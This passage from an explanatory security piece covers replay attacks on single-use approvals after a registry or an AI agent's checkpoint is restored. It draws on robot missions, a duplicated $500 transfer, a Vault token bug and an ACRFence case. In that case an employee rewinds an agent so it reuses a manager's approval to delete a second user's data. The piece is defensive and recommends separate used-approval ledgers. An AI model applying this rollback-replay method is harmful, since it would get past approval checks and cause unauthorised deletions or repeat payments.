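2. The robot completes the mission, and a registry marks it as completed.
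3. The attacker, who has kept the signed mission, tries to get it accepted again.

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that the attacker's chance of winning is zero if the registry is correct and permanent, because the robot's software looks up the mission, finds that it is complete and rejects it. The signature stays valid, so the protection depends entirely on the registry.

If an operator restores the registry from a backup made before the delivery, the mission becomes active again and the attacker can succeed without breaking any cryptography. A nonce doesn't help, because the restored registry has no record of having accepted it. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend stable storage, a trusted remote checkpoint or a counter that can only go up. If the registry saves the counter's value with its data, the software can detect an old backup by comparing the saved value with the current one, but it still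 has to find out which missions are missing.

For the $500 transfer, the damage depends on the age of the backup. If the backup contains the approval in the Issued state, CapLease will compute the same key as before. If the bank still has that key on record, it will return the earlier result. If the backup is older than the approval, the agent's next request creates a new record. Unless that record gets the same identifier as the lost one, the key will be different and the bank will pay again.

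This has happened with other credentials. *ACRFence* cites a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, describing a single-use token that reappeared after a restore and that nobody could revoke.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state is less dangerous if the record of used approvals isn't rewound with it. *ACRFence* describes an employee who gets a manager's approval to delete Alice's data, uses it, and then rewinds the agent to the moment before the deletion. The agent has the approval again and no memory of using it, so the employee tells it to delete Bob's data. When the server checked only the approval's signature, both attempts succeeded. When the server also kept its own record of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

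A shop should therefore keep its ledger separate from the agent's checkpoints. If it has to restore the ledger, it should block new payments until it has compared the restored records with the bank's list of transfers.
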